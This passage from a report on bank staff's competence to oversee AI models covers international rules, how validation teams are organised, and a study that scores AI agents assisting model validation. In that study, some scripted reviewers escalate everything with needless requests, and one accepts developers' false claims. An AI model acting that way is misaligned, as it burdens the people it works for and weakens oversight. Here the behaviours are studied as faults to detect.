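| Why is the threshold there? | Compliance officer | Review cases on both sides of it | Whether the bank should have reported the unflagged ones | Sample size calculations |
| | Model validator | Calculate the yield of added cases and its margin of error | Whether the evidence supports the threshold | Reviewing files |
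| | Internal auditor | Compare the recorded threshold with the live one | Whether risk or staffing determined it | Reviewing files |
| | Senior manager or board member | Explain which errors the bank has chosen to accept | Whether to pay for more reviewers | The calculations |
| What does an output mean? | Compliance officer | State what outcome the score predicts | Whether an alert justifies action against a customer | Calibration tests |
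| | Model validator | Test calibration overall and by group | Whether the label measures what the bank cares about | Re-reviewing labelled cases |
| | Internal auditor | Trace one reported figure back to its data | Whether reports to the board are misleading | Checking every figure |
| | Senior manager or board member | Explain precision and recall in a monthly report | Whether the figures support the decision | Preparing the report |

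Validators need the most technical skill, but they also depend on other people's knowledge. For example, an investigator has to decide which cases in a sample were suspicious before a validator can calculate that 8% of them were.

People can safely delegate a task only if they would notice a bad answer. A board member who hears that the system scores 100% of transactions has to ask whether that means all of the bank's transactions or only those that reached the system. One way to test this skill is to show a manager a report in which precision has risen and see whether they ask if anyone raised the threshold.

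### Competence rules outside the United States

The European Union weakened its general rule on AI skills in 2026. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act had required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller ones. Under the amended article, quoted by 9am.works, organisations need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy" for any individual. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, compliance now depends on the measures an organisation takes, not on the level its staff reach. A record of training courses may therefore help satisfy Article 4, but it is weak evidence that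 staff can find faults in an AI system.

The AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems. Article 26, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. This requirement resembles the expertise and standing in SR 26-2 but doesn't mention independence. It also applies to the people who oversee a system in use, who may be loan officers rather than validators or auditors. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

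Both articles will apply later than planned, from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital. It covers AI and other models. Under it, the regulator expects independent validators to have the expertise and standing to challenge developers, and a senior manager is accountable for managing model risk. A separate competence rule for AI looks unlikely, because the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* favours the regulators' technology-neutral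 approach over new AI-specific rules.

Canada's banking supervisor published its model risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models at all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. The supervisor expects these institutions to give model governance adequate resources and to have models reviewed by people independent of the developers.

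The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to the MAS statement reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Institutions should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the first set covers oversight and risk management, and the second covers capability and controls over a system's life cycle. In the draft guidelines, MAS asked institutions to make sure they had sufficient capabilities and resources for their use of AI, according to a summary by Fintech News Singapore. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for AI agents.

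Words such as "necessary" and "sufficient" leave each organisation to decide how much competence is enough. Staff who challenge an AI system can ask how the organisation decided, and whether it has ever tested anyone's competence.

### Specialist teams or broad training

Survey evidence on these skills is thin, and the figures below don't show how many control staff could find a fault in a model. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 34% of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46% said they understood it only partly. The firms were assessing themselves, and many current systems didn't exist yet. More recent reports mostly describe how many firms use AI. Insurance Times reports that in January 2026 a UK parliamentary committee cited evidence that more than 75% of financial firms used it. Insurance Times also argues that these firms need tailored training to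 fill skills gaps.

One response is to build a small specialist team. Its members get regular practice, and a bank can hire five good validators more easily than it can turn 500 compliance staff into validators. But a small team has limited capacity. If four specialists each complete ten reviews a year and the bank has 200 systems, they will review each system about once every five years. Faults like those at Metro and U.S. Bank could do a great deal of damage in that time.

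Broad training helps more people notice problems, but a short course may also lead to confident, mistaken objections. The documented cases suggest training many people in a few simple methods and leaving the rest to specialists. Ordinary staff knew about the gap at TD Bank, and a spreadsheet would have exposed HSBC's most extreme thresholds, but finding the weakness in the kidney injury models took specialist tests.

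### Expertise or distance from the developers

The people who understand a system best are often those who built it, so a bank that insists on a reviewer who had no part in building it may get one who understands very little. SR 26-2 addresses this by putting the rigour of a review ahead of the reviewer's place in the organisation. This risks letting developers check their own work, as a manager at U.S. Bank did when he wrote the validation of the system he ran.

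A bank can use the developers' knowledge without letting them control the review. Developers can explain the data and answer questions, while the reviewer chooses the tests, obtains the data independently and writes the conclusions. A bank with only a few modellers can have the credit team review the fraud model and the fraud team review the credit model. This works less well if both teams learned the same habits from the same manager or share a bonus. It may therefore still be worth paying an outsider to review the systems that could do the most harm.

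### Internal auditors as substitutes

A bank that is short of validators would lose a check if it used its internal auditors instead. They are already independent, but they could no longer give assurance on validation they had done themselves. The OCC's November framework for examiners lists internal audit, independent challenge, testing and documentation together under a heading for evidence that controls continue to work. A bank with no validators would do better to hire outside ones and have its auditors check their work.

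Auditors also can't fully replace a supervisor. They know their own bank better and can look at its systems all year, but the bank employs them, and they can't fine it or compare it with its competitors. But outside supervision doesn't guarantee that anyone acts, as the warnings to Starling and U.S. Bank showed. According to Insurance Times, the committee's January report also raised concerns that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI in finance.

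### AI tools for validators

Validators can also have an AI agent read a model's documents, run tests and draft findings. Supervisors use AI too. The OCC prepared its examiner framework with AI's help, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

A bank that introduces an AI agent for model validation will often organize its records and automate its standard tests at the same time. If validators then find more faults, the standard tests may be the reason. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes measuring the two effects separately. The bank first compares its current practice with an automated workflow that contains no language model. It then adds an agent for one task and keeps everything else the same. The agent is credited with detecting a fault only if the automated workflow didn't already report it. The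 agent can propose findings and tests but can't approve a model or skip a required test.

The paper tests the scoring method on six versions of an invented credit scorecard, not on a real agent, so it doesn't show how much a real agent adds. The six versions contain five faults, and the automated workflow reported three. One of these was a wrong weight that raised the score of an applicant using 90% of their credit limit from 536 to 561, above the pass mark of 550. The workflow didn't report the other two faults. One group of borrowers had 45 defaults against 20 expected, although the developers' note described the calibration as acceptable, and a study of applicants' districts lacked evidence on how using them affected different groups.

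Ahmadi Achachlouei then scored five scripted reviewers, each following a fixed pattern of behaviour. The records also contained 14 decoys, which are harmless differences that look like faults.

| Scripted reviewer | Faults found, of 5 | Found beyond the automated workflow, of 2 | Decoys wrongly reported, of 14 | Unnecessary requests | False developer claims accepted, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
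| Ideal | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the automated results | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escalates everything | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Reports every difference | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Believes the developers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The last four reviewers have the same result on a simple count of faults, and each judged four of the six versions correctly, but none found a fault that ordinary automation had missed. In this small example, automation found 60% of the faults, so an agent could add at most the other 40%. Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote the faults, the reviewers and the marking rules, so the results show only that the scoring can distinguish these behaviours.

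An agent's advantage may also be temporary. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a calibration check for each group of borrowers to the automated workflow, the workflow caught one of the two faults it had missed. The reviewer that only repeats automated results then found four of the five faults, although it had not improved itself. Under the paper's rules, an agent gets credit for discovering such a fault, but afterwards the bank can use the cheaper check.

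An agent could still save time by explaining faults and drafting reports. If *C* is the fixed cost of the agent, *N* the number of validations, *c* the running cost of each and *r* the hourly cost of staff, the agent pays for itself when it saves more than

$$h^*=\frac{C/N+c}{r}$$

hours per validation. With a fixed cost of $100,000, a running cost of $100 and staff at $150 an hour, that is 34 hours for a bank with 20 validations and 14 hours for a bank with 50. The saving has to be net of the time that people spend checking and correcting the agent's work.

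Ahmadi Achachlouei plans a pilot with a real agent, using 12 separately written cases in two versions each. Two validators will mark the 24 outputs without knowing which arrangement produced them, and a missing output will count as finding none of the faults in its case. The pilot fails if fewer than 20 outputs are complete or if the median marking time is more than half an hour. Even if the agent made no serious error in 12 independent cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 22%, so a good result would justify a larger trial but not unsupervised use.

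### A practical examination

The same scoring can be used to examine people. Examiners build a copy of a monitoring system, plant faults in its data feed, threshold and monthly report, and add harmless decoys. They would plant several of each, such as these:

| Part of the system | Fault | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Accounts that customers open and use on the same day never reach the model | The feed leaves out the bank's own bookkeeping entries |
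| Threshold | The record gives 0.05, but the live system uses 0.50 | Two customer segments have different thresholds, each with good evidence |
| Report | A recall of 90% covers only cases that the system had already flagged | A rule that averages three alerts a week produced none last week |

Candidates get a day with the system, its records and a developer's note that contains a few false assurances. They can run queries and ask for files to review. For each fault they allege, they must submit the evidence and its likely consequence. A second system with no faults tests whether they can conclude that nothing is wrong.

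Suppose the examiners plant ten faults and ten decoys, and three candidates produce these results.

| Candidate | Faults found | Wrong allegations | Share of faults found | Share of allegations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 70% | 88% |
| B | 9 | 9 | 90% | 50% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 30% | 100% |

The last two columns are recall and precision. B finds the most faults, but half of B's allegations are false, and developers who keep receiving false allegations may stop reading them. C makes no false allegations but misses most of the faults. A is probably the best choice for a challenger who works alone, while B might do well in a team where a colleague checks each allegation before it goes out. The bank should set its pass marks before anyone takes the exam, and it may want to fail anyone who misses the most serious fault.

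Two people should mark each paper separately, without knowing the candidate's name. A remark that "data quality could be improved" shouldn't count as finding the missing accounts. Candidates who ask for more documents should lose marks if they can't say what the documents are for. They should also lose marks for accepting a developer's false assurance in one paragraph, even if they question it in another. If the bank's automated checks would report a fault, candidates should earn marks for explaining it, but not for finding it.

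The examination should match the role. A board member could receive only the monthly report and choose which questions to ask. An internal auditor could receive a validator's report that includes a test no model could fail. A compliance officer could work from records and customer files, and a validator could have the same materials plus the scoring software.

Writing a fair examination is difficult. Earlier versions of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test materials passed all of their own checks, 62 out of 62 in one case, but contained nine defects between them. Some wording hinted at the answers, and for a time false alarms carried no penalty. The author found the defects in later reviews, with help from AI. Even the corrected checks missed three reworded hints, so examiners should ask someone who didn't write the examination to check it for clues. They also need to use new faults each time, because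 candidates talk to each other.

One examination is too short to rank good candidates. If the ten faults are a fair sample of those that A might meet, finding seven gives a 95% range for A's true detection rate of about 35% to 93%. Finding 28 of 40 would narrow it to about 53% to 83%. The 40 faults would have to come from several different systems, because a candidate who misunderstands one system may miss most of the faults in it. A day's test can show that someone is not ready for the job, but not whether a candidate who found eight faults is better than one who found seven.

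### Whether the results predict performance at work

No published study appears to have tracked how well people who took an examination like this later challenged AI systems at work. The nearest evidence is on work-sample tests, in which job applicants carry out part of the job. A 2022 review of hiring research by Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation between such tests and later job performance at about 0.33. If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, someone who scores above the median on such a test has about a 61% chance of performing above the median at work. The test result is therefore useful but far from decisive, and the research covers many jobs but not this one.

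The examination also differs from the job in ways that could weaken the link between exam results and job performance. Candidates know that faults are likely, whereas a validator may review many sound models before finding a faulty one. The examination also tests expertise but not standing within the organization, which the testers at U.S. Bank lacked.

A bank could check whether examination scores predict how well staff find faults at work. It would plant faults in test copies that staff review as part of their normal work, without telling them when, and compare the results with their scores. With 30 staff and a measured correlation of 0.33, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.62, so the bank couldn't be sure that the examination predicted anything. It would need about 70 staff for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. Few banks have that many validators,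 so several would have to use the same examination and pool their results.
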